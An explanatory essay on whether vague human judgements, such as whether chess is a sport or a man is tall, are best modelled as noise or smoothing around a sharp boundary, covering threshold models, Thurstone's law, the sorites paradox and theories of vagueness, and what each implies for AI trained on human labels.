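# Can fuzzy human judgements be modelled as noise or smoothing, and what follows for AI that imitates them?

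## What the claim says and the ideas needed to discuss it

Many everyday concepts have unclear boundaries. People agree that tennis is a sport and that sleeping is not, but they disagree about chess, and some change their answer when asked again a month later. The same is largely true of "tall", "fruit" and "wrong". Philosophers and psychologists have puzzled over such judgements for more than a century. The disagreement now matters in practice because developers train AI systems on large collections of human judgements, then grade them against more of these judgements, and have to decide how to interpret the disagreement.

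One answer, the noise view, is that fuzzy human judgements are best treated as noisy or smoothed approximations to a sharper target. A target is the fact or quantity, if there is one, that a judgement must match to be right. On this view, there is a fact about whether chess is a sport, and the fuzziness is in people's answers.

The economist Robin Hanson takes this view of morality. Moral intuitions shift with how a situation is framed and differ between individuals and cultures, and *Minimal Morality* treats this as a sign that they are very noisy clues to moral truth. A reader objected in a comment on the essay that an error rate makes sense only if there is an objectively right answer. Much of the dispute about the noise view is about that objection.

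The objection has no force for some judgements, such as medical diagnoses. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Olivier Sibony, who wrote *Noise* (2021) with Daniel Kahneman and Cass Sunstein, says that if two doctors give a patient different diagnoses, at least one of them must be wrong. When two people disagree about chess, it is much less obvious that at least one of them must be wrong.

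### Four explanations of a split

Suppose 100 people answer the chess question, 60 with yes and 40 with no, and 15 of them change their answer when asked again a month later. These figures are invented, but Verheyen, White and Égré (2019), in *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies*, asked students questions of this kind twice, about a month apart. At least four things could explain such figures, alone or in combination.

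The simplest is random error, or noise, which varies unpredictably between judgements and shrinks when someone averages many independent ones. Ten people who measure a table with the same tape will get slightly different lengths, and their average will usually be closer to the truth than a typical single reading. In the chess case, one respondent misreads the question, another is tired, and a third happens to have watched a tournament the night before. For a yes-or-no question, averaging means taking the majority answer, which recovers the target only if people are more likely to be right than wrong. Independence matters too. Sibony points out that when the boss speaks first in a meeting, the others drift towards the boss's figure. This narrows the spread of answers but doesn't necessarily reduce the error.

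Systematic error, also called bias, recurs in the same kind of case, and averaging does not remove it. If the tape has stretched, all ten readings are too short, and so is their average. In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein illustrate it with a team at a shooting arcade whose shots land close together but away from the bull's-eye, so that one would expect the next shot to land there too. Suppose that chess is a sport under the correct rule, but that many people have picked up the idea from television that sport involves running about. They will err in the same direction, and asking a thousand more people with the same habits will only make the wrong answer look better supported. The two kinds of error often occur together. In Sibony's example of a kitchen renovation, everybody underestimates how long the work will take (systematic error), but by different amounts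 (noise).

Kahneman uses "noise" somewhat more broadly than this report does. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, he tells Nesterak that the noise of most interest is variability between individuals, such as judges who pass very different sentences for the same crime. A judge who is always harsh does not vary unpredictably. The harshness remains when we average that judge's own sentences, and it cancels, at least partly, only when we average over many judges. So whether a personal leaning behaves like noise or like systematic error depends on what we average over.

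Kahneman also defines noise as "unwanted variability", and remarks that nobody wants all film reviewers to be identical. This definition matters for the "noise audit" he recommends, in which an organisation gives the same case to many interchangeable employees and measures the spread of their answers. The auditor does not need to know the correct answer. But an audit of the chess question would find a lot of spread, which would count as error only if we also assumed that the question has a correct answer.

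A third possibility is that people consistently mean different things by "sport". *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity* (Verheyen and Storms, 2013) illustrates this with hiking and darts. Someone who thinks of sport as strenuous activity will find hiking the better example, while someone who thinks of rules and competition will prefer darts. Chess fits the first meaning poorly and the second well, so these two people will disagree about it even though neither has made a mistake.

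In *How do people use and appraise concepts?*, the psychologist James Hampton describes a concept such as sport as a set of weighted properties (it is competitive, it requires training, it involves physical exertion) and a threshold. An activity counts as a sport if its properties carry enough total weight to reach the threshold. Chess has some of these properties and lacks others, so it falls near the threshold, where small differences between people decide the answer. People can differ in the weights, which is a difference of criteria, or in the threshold, which is a difference of cut-off. For example, two people may agree that physical effort is what counts but disagree about whether hiking is a sport, because one of them requires more effort than the other. Verheyen and colleagues note that researchers no longer treat such differences as mistakes, but as "faultless disagreement", in which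 several equally competent ways of applying the word exist side by side.

Even standard examples of noise include differences of meaning. Sibony counts performance ratings among the noisiest judgements in business, and says this is partly because "an outstanding performer" may mean different things to different managers. A company may have good reason to eliminate this difference, but it is a difference in what the raters are measuring, not an error in measuring the same thing.

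The last explanation is that the concept has no exact boundary. A concept is vague if it has no evident sharp boundary and has borderline cases, to which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* separates two sorts of borderline case. In a relative case, the available methods fail to settle the question but better ones might. For example, a mother who cannot tell by looking whether her son is obese calculates his body mass index. In an absolute case, no method of inquiry could settle the question, so if chess is an absolute borderline case of "sport", there is nothing further to find out. Hampton, in a chapter of Marques and Wikforss's collection *Shifting Concepts* (2020), observes that there seems to be no higher authority to consult about whether an avocado is a fruit or trampolining a sport. Philosophers dispute whether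 vague concepts might still have hidden boundaries.

Vagueness is easy to confuse with a difference of meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes them by whether a speaker can clear things up by saying which meaning was intended, which works for a word with two meanings but not for a borderline case. For example, if one person counts hiking as a sport and another counts darts, they can settle the argument by agreeing that "sport" means something physically demanding. They may still hesitate over golf, because that definition doesn't specify how demanding an activity has to be.

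Of the 100 people, 15 changed their answers after a month. If each answer depended only on a six-in-ten chance of saying yes, nearly half would have switched, so something in the other answers is stable. The 15 who switched seem to be the best evidence for random error, since their meanings and habits presumably did not change much in a month, but there are other possible explanations. A person may have two meanings of "sport" available and use a different one each time, or may think either answer will do for chess. Repeat-judgement experiments try to distinguish these possibilities.

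The overall pattern of answers does not decide the matter either. *Borel on the Heap* (Égré and Barberousse, 2014) reports that the mathematician Émile Borel published what is probably the first statistical account of vagueness in 1907, and based it on the bell-shaped law that describes errors of measurement. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Borel thought that questions about whether a word like "heap" applies are "badly put, if one requires a yes or no answer". His account resembles the noise view in its mathematics, but it does not assume that each question has a correct yes or no answer that people can get wrong.

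### Smoothing and overfitting

The second half of the noise view concerns smoothing, which means estimating a value from similar cases, or penalising abrupt changes, so that the fitted function varies gradually. Suppose a weather station records the temperature every ten minutes, and each reading is then replaced with the average of the readings around it. Averaging removes most of the thermometer's stray errors. But if a cold front made the temperature drop suddenly at noon, the averaged record will show a gradual decline.

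People may do something similar with concepts. Suppose a child hears adults call football and tennis sports, and call poker and jigsaw puzzles games or pastimes. The child then learns about chess, which resembles tennis in some ways and poker in others. Asked whether chess is a sport, the child says "sort of". Even if the adults' rule had a sharp edge, the child's estimate of it would be blurred, because the child had no example close enough to the edge.

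Unlike noise, this kind of blur remains when answers are averaged. A person who smooths can give the same intermediate answer every time, and others who learned from the same examples will give intermediate answers about the same cases. If the concept has a sharp boundary, the distortion that smoothing leaves near it is systematic error. If it has no sharp boundary, the gradual slope may represent the concept accurately.

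Smoothing guards against overfitting, which means fitting a theory so closely to the data that it also fits the errors in them and predicts new cases worse. A curve that passes through every thermometer reading reproduces each stray error and predicts the next day's readings badly. Similarly, a rule that agrees with every answer the 100 people gave about chess on one afternoon has to include odd exceptions for the person who ticked the wrong box, and those exceptions will fail when the same people answer again. Hanson draws on the usual practice in curve fitting, which is to fit a simpler curve when one expects more noise in the data. But if the exceptions came from a second, stable meaning of "sport", a simpler rule would wrongly leave that meaning out.

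### How an AI system learns from human judgements

Developers collect human judgements in three main forms. In the first, people attach labels, such as calling an activity a sport or a message abusive. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the procedure for a program that sorts pictures of plants. The program gives each picture a score for every category and converts the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts the program to reduce its loss, a number that grows as the probabilities depart from people's labels. The category with the highest probability usually becomes the program's answer for a new picture.

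In the second form, a person reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Developers commonly use many such choices to train a separate model that scores any answer, with higher scores for the sort of answer people tend to pick. They then adjust the AI system so that its answers earn higher scores. In the third form, people give the scores themselves, say from one to seven, and a model learns to predict them. Sibony expects comparisons to be less noisy than scores, since people who disagree about what deserves a "four" may still agree on which of two candidates is better.

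An imitator is an AI system trained in any of these ways to give the judgements that people give. Developers grade an imitator by comparing its answers with human judgements they held back during training. They can record those judgements as a hard label, which is a single category treated as the right answer, or as a soft label, which is a probability for each category. For chess, which 60 people out of 100 called a sport, the hard label is "sport" and the soft label is 60 per cent "sport" and 40 per cent "not a sport". An imitator that gives "sport" a probability of 99 per cent gets full marks if the grader only checks its top answer against the hard label, but it is badly overconfident compared with the soft label.

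### Why the diagnosis matters

If the split over chess is noise, the hard label is a sensible choice. Developers should then gather more independent answers and train on the majority answer, since the 40 dissenting answers hold no information about chess worth keeping.

Collecting more answers does not reduce systematic error. To correct the labels, developers would need evidence about the target that does not come from the same people, such as an expert ruling or a measurement. Unless they correct the labels, the imitator learns the error too. Sibony argues that algorithms in general remove noise, because the same input produces the same output, but that people who train them on biased judgements may build the bias in.

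When people mean different things by a word, a majority vote hides the difference. If 60 people use "sport" in a sense that includes chess and 40 use it in a sense that doesn't, the vote records only "chess is a sport", and an imitator trained on that label will treat the 40 as mistaken. Developers can instead record who gave which answer, or ask questions that separate the meanings, such as "Is chess physically demanding?" and "Is chess competitive?" A soft label alone keeps the proportions of the answers but not the reasons for them, so it looks the same whether two groups firmly disagree or every person is unsure.

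If chess is a borderline case, an imitator that reports the uncertainty needs no correction. Sometimes people still have to decide, as when a chess club applies for a town's sports funding. The town can draw a line and defend it as simple, useful and close to ordinary usage. But the line is the town's decision, so an imitator that fails to reproduce it from people's ordinary answers has not made an error about what "sport" means.

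## How to write a fuzzy judgement as noise or as smoothing

Height is easier to model than sport, because a tape measure gives everybody the same number. Suppose people judge whether various men are tall, and the share who answer "yes" rises gradually, from almost none for a man of 165 cm to almost all for a man of 195 cm. Two mechanisms could produce this gradual rise even if "tall" had a sharp boundary. People might apply a sharp rule unreliably, or they might have learned a blurred version of the rule and apply it quite reliably.

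### A threshold and a random disturbance

The noise model needs a quantity x (here, height), a threshold t, and a random disturbance e, which is sometimes positive and sometimes negative. A person who misjudges heights by a few centimetres in effect adds e to x, and answers "yes" when the result exceeds the threshold:

x + e > t

Perception researchers use the same rule. *Challenging the fixed-criterion model of perceptual decision-making* describes an observer who looks for a faint signal and answers "present" when a noisy internal measurement exceeds a threshold, called the criterion.

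To turn the rule into a curve, we have to say how large the disturbances are. The usual choice is the bell-shaped normal distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation σ, which means that about two thirds of the disturbances are smaller than σ in either direction. The person answers "yes" whenever e is larger than t − x, so

P(yes) = Φ((x − t) / σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies less than z standard deviations above its average. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science draws this curve for "tall" with a threshold centred on 180 cm and a standard deviation of 5 cm. A man of 175 cm is then one standard deviation short, and 16 per cent of disturbances are large enough to lift him over the threshold.

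| Height | Distance from the threshold | Chance of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 170 cm | −2σ | 2% |
| 175 cm | −1σ | 16% |
| 180 cm | 0 | 50% |
| 185 cm | +1σ | 84% |
| 190 cm | +2σ | 98% |

Without the disturbance, the chance of "yes" would jump from 0 to 100 per cent at 180 cm. The width of the slope depends only on σ. If people could measure each man and cut σ to 1 cm, the chance of "yes" for a man of 178 cm would fall from 34 to 2 per cent.

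The curve crosses 50 per cent at the threshold, so the majority of many independent answers changes from "no" to "yes" at 180 cm, however gradual the slope. For a man of 175 cm, each answer has an 84 per cent chance of agreeing with the threshold, and a majority of eleven answers is wrong less than once in 200 times. For a man of 179 cm, the chance is only 58 per cent, and it takes about a hundred answers for the majority to be right 95 per cent of the time. This assumes that the disturbances average to zero. If everybody overestimated heights by 2 cm, the majority would change at 178 cm instead.

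### From Borel's heap to "clearly tall"

Borel's 1907 essay was about the ancient paradox of the heap. One grain of wheat is not a heap and a million grains are, yet a single extra grain never seems to make the difference. Borel thought it obviously ridiculous that 2,342 grains might fall short of a heap while 2,343 made one. His error curve replaced the sudden step with a smooth S-shaped rise, and he saw the fluctuation in people's answers as a reason to doubt that there was an exact limit. A supporter of the noise view would take the 50 per cent point on the same curve to be the limit.

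Twenty years later, the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), applied similar mathematics to comparisons, such as which of two samples of handwriting is better. One observer will give different answers about the same pair on different occasions. Thurstone concluded that the impression a sample makes is not fixed, and called the spread of these impressions its "discriminal dispersion". The observer prefers sample A when A happens to make the better impression on that occasion. The law then gives the distance between the samples:

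S_A − S_B = z √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2rσ_Aσ_B)

Here S_A and S_B are the most common impressions of the two samples, σ_A and σ_B are their dispersions, and r is the correlation between their fluctuations. The number z comes from the share of comparisons that A wins, and is 0 at 50 per cent and 1 at 84 per cent. The correlation matters because an observer in a generous mood may think better of both samples, and this shared change cancels out in the comparison. With equal dispersions and no correlation, a sample that wins 84 per cent of the time is 1.41 dispersions better than the other. The Bradley-Terry model, which developers use to train AI systems on people's choices, has nearly the same form.

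Replacing sample B with a threshold gives the model for "tall", except that the threshold can now fluctuate too. Thurstone's *Psychophysical Analysis* states that a judgement depends on the variability of two processes, one that identifies the standard and one that identifies the thing being compared with it. According to Thurstone's *A Mental Unit of Measurement*, an ordinary error of observation combines the effects of both.

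Thurstone calls the psychological scale "at best an artificial construct" and spaces it so that the impressions of each handwriting sample form a normal distribution. S_A is just the centre of these impressions for sample A. Treating it as a true excellence that observers get wrong adds an assumption the model doesn't need.

Thurstone first stated the law for one observer who makes each comparison many times, then extended it to a group whose members each make every comparison once. He thought the extension was safe unless the judges split into groups that like or dislike particular features of a sample. If half the judges value neatness and the other half value flourish, for example, their answers do not scatter around one common impression. The two meanings of "sport" create the same problem. It is serious for AI developers because their data often contain only one answer from each person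 about each item.

In 2017 the philosopher Paul Égré, drawing on Borel, built a model in which people represent magnitudes such as height or loudness with noise and compare them with a personal criterion. The criterion can change with the wording, and is higher for "clearly tall" than for "tall". If the criterion for "clearly tall" were 185 cm, a man of 180 cm would have a 16 per cent chance of counting as clearly tall, compared with a 50 per cent chance of counting as tall. The higher criterion moves the whole curve 5 cm to the right without changing how accurately people perceive height.

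Égré uses the same idea to explain why people accept apparent contradictions. Some people agree that a man of middling height is "tall and not tall", and some of them reject both "he is tall" and "he is not tall" when asked about each separately. With a single criterion of 180 cm, nobody should agree that he is "tall and not tall", because one impression of his height cannot fall on both sides of 180.

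Shifting criteria can produce this pattern. Suppose that people are strict about the separate sentences, so that "tall" requires an impression above 185 cm and "not tall" requires one below 175 cm. A man who seems to be 180 cm fails both tests. The strict criteria would make the combined sentence impossible to satisfy, so people relax them when they hear it: "tall" now requires only more than 175 cm, and "not tall" only less than 185 cm. The man who seems to be 180 cm passes both. With σ at 5 cm, 68 per cent of the impressions of a man who really is 180 cm fall between 175 and 185, against 16 per cent for a man of 170 or 190. People should therefore accept the contradiction most often in the middle of the range. (Multiplying the chances of the two halves would give the wrong answer, since both halves depend on the same impression.)

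The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. Égré compared the model with an earlier experiment on height and found that the answers about the man of middling height fell within the predicted range, but considered the test unreliable because the experiment had so few items. In an experiment on colours, the curves for "blue" and "not blue" crossed at about 50 per cent, so there was no need to assume strict criteria for the separate sentences. Égré suggests that the difference may be due to layout, because participants in the height experiment saw all the sentences together, whereas those in the colour experiment saw the combined sentence in a separate block. If this is right, the layout of a questionnaire can change the apparent threshold.

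The model also treats "neither tall nor not tall" the same as "tall and not tall". An impression between 175 and 185 cm fails both strict tests, which again gives 68 per cent for a man of 180 cm. But *A Quantum Probability Explanation in Fock Space for Borderline Contradictions* (2013) reports that people accept "neither" more readily. Égré leaves this difference aside.

### Three ways to get the same curve

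The formula above adds the disturbance to the height, as if people misperceived it. Suppose instead that people perceive heights perfectly but each person's threshold varies from one occasion to the next, perhaps because they have just been talking to a basketball player. If the threshold varies around 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm, it is below 175 cm on 16 per cent of occasions, so a man of 175 cm again has a 16 per cent chance of a "yes".

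Or suppose that each person perceives heights perfectly and has a fixed threshold, but the thresholds differ between people, with an average of 180 cm and a standard deviation of 5 cm. Sixteen per cent of the crowd have a threshold below 175 cm, and those people always say "yes" to the man of 175 cm.

The three accounts give exactly the same curve, so one answer per person cannot show which account, or which mixture of them, is correct. When the sources of variation are independent and normally distributed, the squares of their standard deviations add, so perceptual noise of 3 cm and thresholds that vary by 4 cm together produce a spread of 5 cm (9 + 16 = 25). Asking 100,000 people instead of 100 would measure that spread more precisely but would not show how much of it comes from each source.

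This causes trouble even in laboratory work on perception. *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making* points out that criteria vary noticeably from trial to trial, so the standard analysis, which assumes a fixed criterion, gives biased estimates of thresholds and slopes. In the example above, a researcher who assumed a fixed threshold would report perceptual noise of 5 cm when it was really 3 cm. Researchers can separate some of these sources of variation by asking the same people again.

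The three accounts have different consequences for the noise view. If people misperceive heights, those who said "yes" to the man of 175 cm were wrong by their own standard, and a tape measure would change their minds. If people have different fixed thresholds, nobody has made a mistake. The 50 per cent point is only the middle of their thresholds, and it gives a person whose threshold is 174 cm no reason to change it. If a person's threshold varies over time, a given answer may depart from their usual standard, but that standard is not necessarily correct.

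Detecting faint signals is a useful comparison, because the experimenter knows whether there was a signal. An observer who lowers the criterion detects more of the real signals but also reports more that were not there. The choice of criterion depends on which mistakes to avoid, but the observer is still judging whether there was a signal. People can be wrong about a man's height in the same way. But for "he is tall" to be wrong when they know his height, some particular threshold would have to be the correct one, and the S-shaped curve is not evidence that one is.

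The model extends to concepts that can't be measured physically. Verheyen and colleagues used a model of this kind for "sport" and other categories. Each item has a strength β, the extent to which it meets a criterion for membership, and each person has a threshold θ. The chance of a "yes" is an S-shaped function of β − θ and is 50 per cent when the two are equal. A parameter α sets the steepness of the curve, so a small α has the same effect as a large σ. The model also allows for groups with different criteria, such as the two meanings of "sport", by giving each group its own strengths.

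But now researchers have to estimate β from the same answers they want to explain. There are no centimetres, so the unit is also arbitrary. Signal detection models usually set the standard deviation of the noise to 1, a choice that *The interpretation of behavior-model correlations in unidentified cognitive models* calls essentially arbitrary. If we doubled every strength, every threshold and the noise, the model would predict the same answers. So for "sport" or "wrong", we can measure the noise only relative to the distances between items.

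The curve need not describe anyone's errors or fluctuations. The game theorist Barton Lipman defined a vague language as one in which a speaker sometimes uses different words for the same thing, for example by calling a man of 185 cm "tall" half the time and "short" the other half. Lipman showed that when speaker and listener want the same outcome, choosing words at random never works better than following a fixed rule. If one word serves them better, the speaker should always use it, and if both serve equally well, always using one does no harm. On this definition, vagueness looks like a defect, or at best harmless, which fits the noise view.

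In *Explaining vague language*, Égré and Spector (2024) argue that random use and vagueness are different things. A square is both a rectangle and a rhombus. Someone who picks between these two words at random for a square is using precise words unpredictably, and the square is not a borderline case of either. On their account, "tall" is vague because it means "taller than t" with the value of t left open.

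A listener who is unsure of t can use the S-shaped curve to estimate height from the word "tall". Suppose a man is equally likely to be 175 or 185 cm tall, and a friend calls him tall. With the figures above, the chance that he is 185 cm rises from 50 to 84 per cent. "Taller than 180 cm" would have ruled out 175 cm, but the friend may not have known enough to say that. The 5 cm now measures how vague the word is, and neither person has made a mistake.

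### Averaging over neighbours and penalising jumps

Smoothing happens earlier, when somebody learns the concept from examples. The simplest version averages nearby examples. Suppose each example is labelled 1 for "tall" or 0 for "not tall", and the true boundary is 180 cm. To judge a man of 178 cm, the learner averages the examples within 5 cm of him, from 173 to 183 cm. If the examples are evenly spaced, three tenths of them are above the boundary, so the estimate is 0.3, although the right value is 0. The estimates rise in a straight line from 0 at 175 cm to 1 at 185 cm.

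The learner accepts this distortion because examples contain errors. Suppose that there is one example for each centimetre of height, and that each carries an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.3. Averaging n examples divides this by √n, so ten examples leave an error of about 0.09. But a wider window also brings in men who are less like the one in question. Statisticians call the average distortion "bias" and the remaining random scatter "variance", and combine them as follows:

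average squared error = bias² + variance

The best window depends on where the boundary is. The table shows the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) for a man far from the boundary and a man close to it.

| Window each way | Examples averaged | Typical error at 170 cm | Typical error at 178 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cm | 4 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 5 cm | 10 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| 10 cm | 20 | 0.07 | 0.41 |

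The widest window works best at 170 cm, because it includes only men who are not tall and averages out more of the errors in judging them. It works worst at 178 cm, which is near the boundary. A learner could use a narrow window there, but only if it already knew where the boundary was, and then it would have little need to estimate it.

The other common method is to fit the whole curve at once while charging a price for roughness. If y₁, y₂ and so on are the examples in order of height, and f₁, f₂ and so on are the learner's estimates, the learner chooses the estimates that minimise

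Σ (yᵢ − fᵢ)² + λ Σ (fᵢ₊₁ − fᵢ)²

The first sum is the ordinary least-squares measure of how badly the estimates fit the examples. The second is the roughness penalty, which grows when neighbouring estimates differ, and λ sets its weight. If λ is zero, the learner reproduces every example, including any errors, while a very large λ makes it give every height nearly the same value.

In between, the penalty turns a step into a slope because it squares the changes. The square of a single jump of 1 is 1, while the squares of ten steps of 0.1 add up to only 0.1. With one error-free example per centimetre and λ = 2, the estimate half a centimetre below the boundary is 0.33, and it halves with each further centimetre, to 0.17 and then 0.08. Above the boundary the estimates mirror these. A penalty that adds up the changes without squaring them is the same for a single jump as for ten small steps,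 so it gives the learner no reason to spread the rise out. Smoothing can therefore blur a real boundary or leave it fairly sharp, depending on the method, and it is an open question which method, if any, resembles what people do.

Hanson's preference for simpler moral theories applies a similar penalty to ethics, with moral intuitions as the examples.

### What each model predicts at a real boundary

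Noise describes how judgements arise, whereas smoothing describes how a learner fills the gaps between examples. Both can be true of the same person, who may have learned a blurred concept and also apply it erratically. The two are easy to confuse because their curves look alike. At 178 cm, the noise model gives a 34 per cent chance of "yes" and the 5 cm window gives an estimate of 0.3. If we read that estimate as a chance of "yes", we could not reliably tell the two apart from a hundred answers.

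But an estimate of 0.3 need not produce a split vote. A learner who must answer yes or no, and who says "yes" whenever the estimate is above one half, will say "no" to the 178 cm man every time. If the examples are evenly spaced and contain no errors, the answers switch from "no" to "yes" at exactly 180 cm. Smoothing alone therefore explains why people say "sort of" or choose the middle of a rating scale. Explaining why 34 people out of 100 say "yes" requires something more, such as different examples for different learners, or learners who answer "yes" with a probability equal to their estimate.

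The two models also imply different ways to make the slope steeper. If the slope comes from noisy perception, better measurement will help, although the majority answer will be right even without it if the errors are centred on zero. If the slope comes from smoothing, the learner needs examples close to the boundary, such as a man of 179 cm whom people call "not tall" and a man of 181 cm whom they call "tall". These examples allow a narrower window, while asking the same learner again will not help.

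Gaps in the examples can also move the boundary. Suppose a group of learners has seen men up to 176 cm labelled "not tall" and men from 190 cm upwards labelled "tall", but nobody in between. If they judge each new man by the single most similar example, their answers will change at 183 cm, halfway across the gap. They will all call a man of 182 cm "not tall", and will do so again next month. If the real boundary is at 180 cm, they are all wrong, although their answers show no sign of noise.

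An AI that learns to imitate human judgements can add uncertainty of its own. Suppose the people who supply the labels draw a sharp line at 180 cm, but the training examples contain few men near that height. The AI may then give a man of 178 cm a 30 per cent chance of being tall. A developer should ask several people about men of 178 cm before treating that figure as evidence about the concept, because their answers may show that the uncertainty comes only from the AI.

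## Deciding whether borderline cases have a correct answer

Suppose a hundred people know that a man is 181 cm tall, and 60 of them call him tall while 40 do not. Either group can be mistaken only if "tall" has a correct threshold. Philosophers disagree about whether it has one, and the paradox of the heap shows the problems with each answer.

### The sorites paradox

Philosophers call this puzzle the sorites paradox, from the Greek word for a heap, and usually credit it to Eubulides, who lived in the fourth century BC. It works for almost any vague word:

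1. A man of 195 cm is tall.
2. If a man of any given height is tall, then a man one millimetre shorter is also tall.
3. So a man of 194.9 cm is tall, and therefore a man of 194.8 cm is tall, and so on.
4. After 450 such steps, a man of 150 cm is tall.

The conclusion is plainly false, although no step towards it looks wrong. We can't simply accept it, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) points out, these arguments come in pairs. Someone who starts from a man of 150 cm, who is not tall, and adds a millimetre at a time will conclude that a man of 195 cm is not tall. Accepting both arguments would mean that everyone is both tall and not tall.

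Most philosophers therefore reject step 2. But in standard logic, if step 2 is false, there is some height at which a man is tall while a man one millimetre shorter is not. The noise view requires a sharp boundary of this kind.

### A sharp boundary that nobody can find

Epistemicists accept the boundary and say that vagueness is our ignorance of where it lies. The philosopher Timothy Williamson gave the theory its best-known defence in his book *Vagueness* (1994). In *Reply to Yli-Vakkuri*, he describes borderline cases as "just cases of unavoidable ignorance" and explains the ignorance by arguing that knowledge requires a margin for error.

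Suppose the boundary for "tall" is 180.3 cm, and somebody correctly says that a man of 180.5 cm is tall. The boundary depends on how English speakers in general use the word. If they had used it very slightly more strictly, the boundary might have been 180.7 cm. Nobody would have noticed the difference, and the same person would have made the same statement, which would then have been false. So the speaker was right by luck, which is not knowledge. We can know that a man of 195 cm is tall, because no slight change in usage would move the boundary that far, but nobody can know whether a man is tall if his height falls within a certain band around the boundary. A better tape measure would not make the band narrower, since the risk of error comes from the meaning of the word.

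This theory fits the noise view best. It implies that when people split 60 to 40 over whether the man of 181 cm is tall, one group is right and the other wrong, even if nobody can tell which.

However, epistemicism fits the threshold-plus-noise model less well than it seems to. The model places the boundary at the height where half of a large enough group say "yes". If that height were guaranteed to be the boundary, a large enough survey would reveal it, but epistemicism holds that the boundary is unknowable. Someone who relies on epistemicism to claim that a boundary exists therefore cannot also rely on the majority to find it.

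The main objection is that nothing in the way people use "tall" seems to put the boundary at 180.3 cm rather than 180.4. Nature may partly determine what a word like "gold" applies to, because the word refers to a particular substance whatever its speakers believe about it. But nature doesn't set a boundary for "tall" or "thin" in this way.

Williamson replies that meaning does depend on use, in the sense that a word's meaning could not have been different unless people had used the word differently. Nobody can calculate the boundary from use, but no rival theorist can calculate meanings from use either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Williamson compares the boundary to the weather far in the future, which depends on more small causes than anyone can track. The comparison helps to explain how a boundary could exist even though we can't work out where it is. But while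 we can check a weather forecast when the day comes, we can never observe where the boundary of "tall" lies, so we would have no way to recognise the correct formula for turning usage into boundaries even if we had it.

Critics ask what could make one answer true when people are exactly as ready to call a man "tall" as "not tall". Williamson says that "he is tall" is false unless usage makes it true. This default helps less with a name like "Kilimanjaro", which may fit two slightly different stretches of land equally well, with neither of them the default. It is also awkward for the noise view. If an even split counts as balanced usage, the man at the 50 per cent point is not tall, so the boundary lies somewhere above that point. Most people would then be wrong to call the men between that point and the boundary tall, and asking more people would not correct the error.

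Some critics find it hard even to take an attitude towards a hidden boundary. Hartry Field denies that a rational person could fear having just crossed the threshold into old age. An epistemicist can answer by imagining that you bet, for every day of your life, that you did not become old on that day. If you are old by the end, you must have lost one of the bets, so you should have given each day some small chance of being the day you became old. But this assumes that one particular bet was the losing one, which the critics deny.

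Williamson (1996), in *What makes it a heap?*, argues that much of the resistance to epistemicism comes from assuming that we can derive all truths from the truths in some suitable language. Without that assumption, our failure to derive a boundary does not show that there isn't one. This is a fair defence, but it gives no reason to believe the boundary exists. The main reason to believe in it is that epistemicism keeps standard logic and solves the sorites paradox.

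Wright (1994), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, rejects the theory that vague terms have hidden boundaries, but credits it with exposing the common mistake of treating "no fact of the matter" as an observation. We observe that people hesitate and disagree. The claim that there is no fact of the matter is a theory about these observations, and it needs an argument as much as the claim that there is a hidden boundary.

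### Many possible boundaries, or degrees of truth

Supervaluationists think that the way we use a vague word limits where its boundary could be but doesn't settle on one place. In *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975), Kit Fine argues that a sentence that is already true or false should stay that way when we make it more precise. But a borderline sentence can become either true or false, depending on how we make it precise, so it must have been neither beforehand.

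Suppose we could draw the line for "tall" anywhere from 175 to 185 cm and still respect the word's ordinary use. A man of 190 cm is tall wherever we draw the line, so "he is tall" is true. Whether a man of 181 cm is tall depends on where we draw it, so "he is tall" is neither true nor false of him. "He is either tall or not tall" is still true of him, because it holds wherever we draw the line.

This also deals with the paradox, because step 2 fails on every way of drawing the line. Each way has a last tall height, but a different one each time. Supervaluationists therefore say that there is a last tall height, although it is not true of any particular height that it is the last. Critics find this evasive. If someone tells you that there is a spy in the office, you expect some particular person to be the spy.

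On this theory, neither "tall" nor "not tall" is true of the man of 181 cm, so the 60% who chose one label are no closer to the truth than the 40% who chose the other. The correct label would be "undecided". Developers could give labellers a third option for borderline cases, but people would still disagree about where "clearly tall" ends and "borderline" begins, and we can construct a sorites paradox for that boundary too.

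Lotfi Zadeh's fuzzy logic gives each statement a degree of truth, from 0 for completely false to 1 for completely true, instead of sorting statements into two or three categories. Suppose the truth of "he is tall" rises evenly from 0 at 175 cm to 1 at 185 cm, making it 0.6 for a man of 181 cm. Taking away a millimetre lowers the truth by 0.01, and on the usual rule this makes each instance of step 2 true to degree 0.99. The argument is tempting because each step is nearly true, but a hundred steps lower the truth of "he is tall" from 1 to 0.

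A 60 per cent share of "yes" answers and a truth of 0.6 measure different things, just as a share of votes differs from a smoothed estimate. If a statement is true to degree 0.6 and people can only answer "yes" or "no", "yes" is off by 0.4 and "no" by 0.6, so both groups are partly wrong, but those who say "yes" are closer. The noise view then has a correct value to aim for again, though that value is a matter of degree. People's answers may scatter around 0.6, and a developer who averages away the scatter should keep the gradual slope between clear "yes" and clear "no" cases, because replacing it with a sharp line would introduce an error.

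Combined statements are a problem for the theory. In standard fuzzy logic, an "or" statement is only as true as the truer of its two halves. But you may be happy to say that a man is "tall or of average height" even when you are not prepared to say either half alone, and the rule makes the combined statement no truer than one of those halves. Dorothy Edgington's version avoids the problem by combining degrees the way probabilities combine. "Tall or not tall" then has degree 1, as in classical logic, whereas Zadeh's rule would give it 0.6 for the man of 181 cm.

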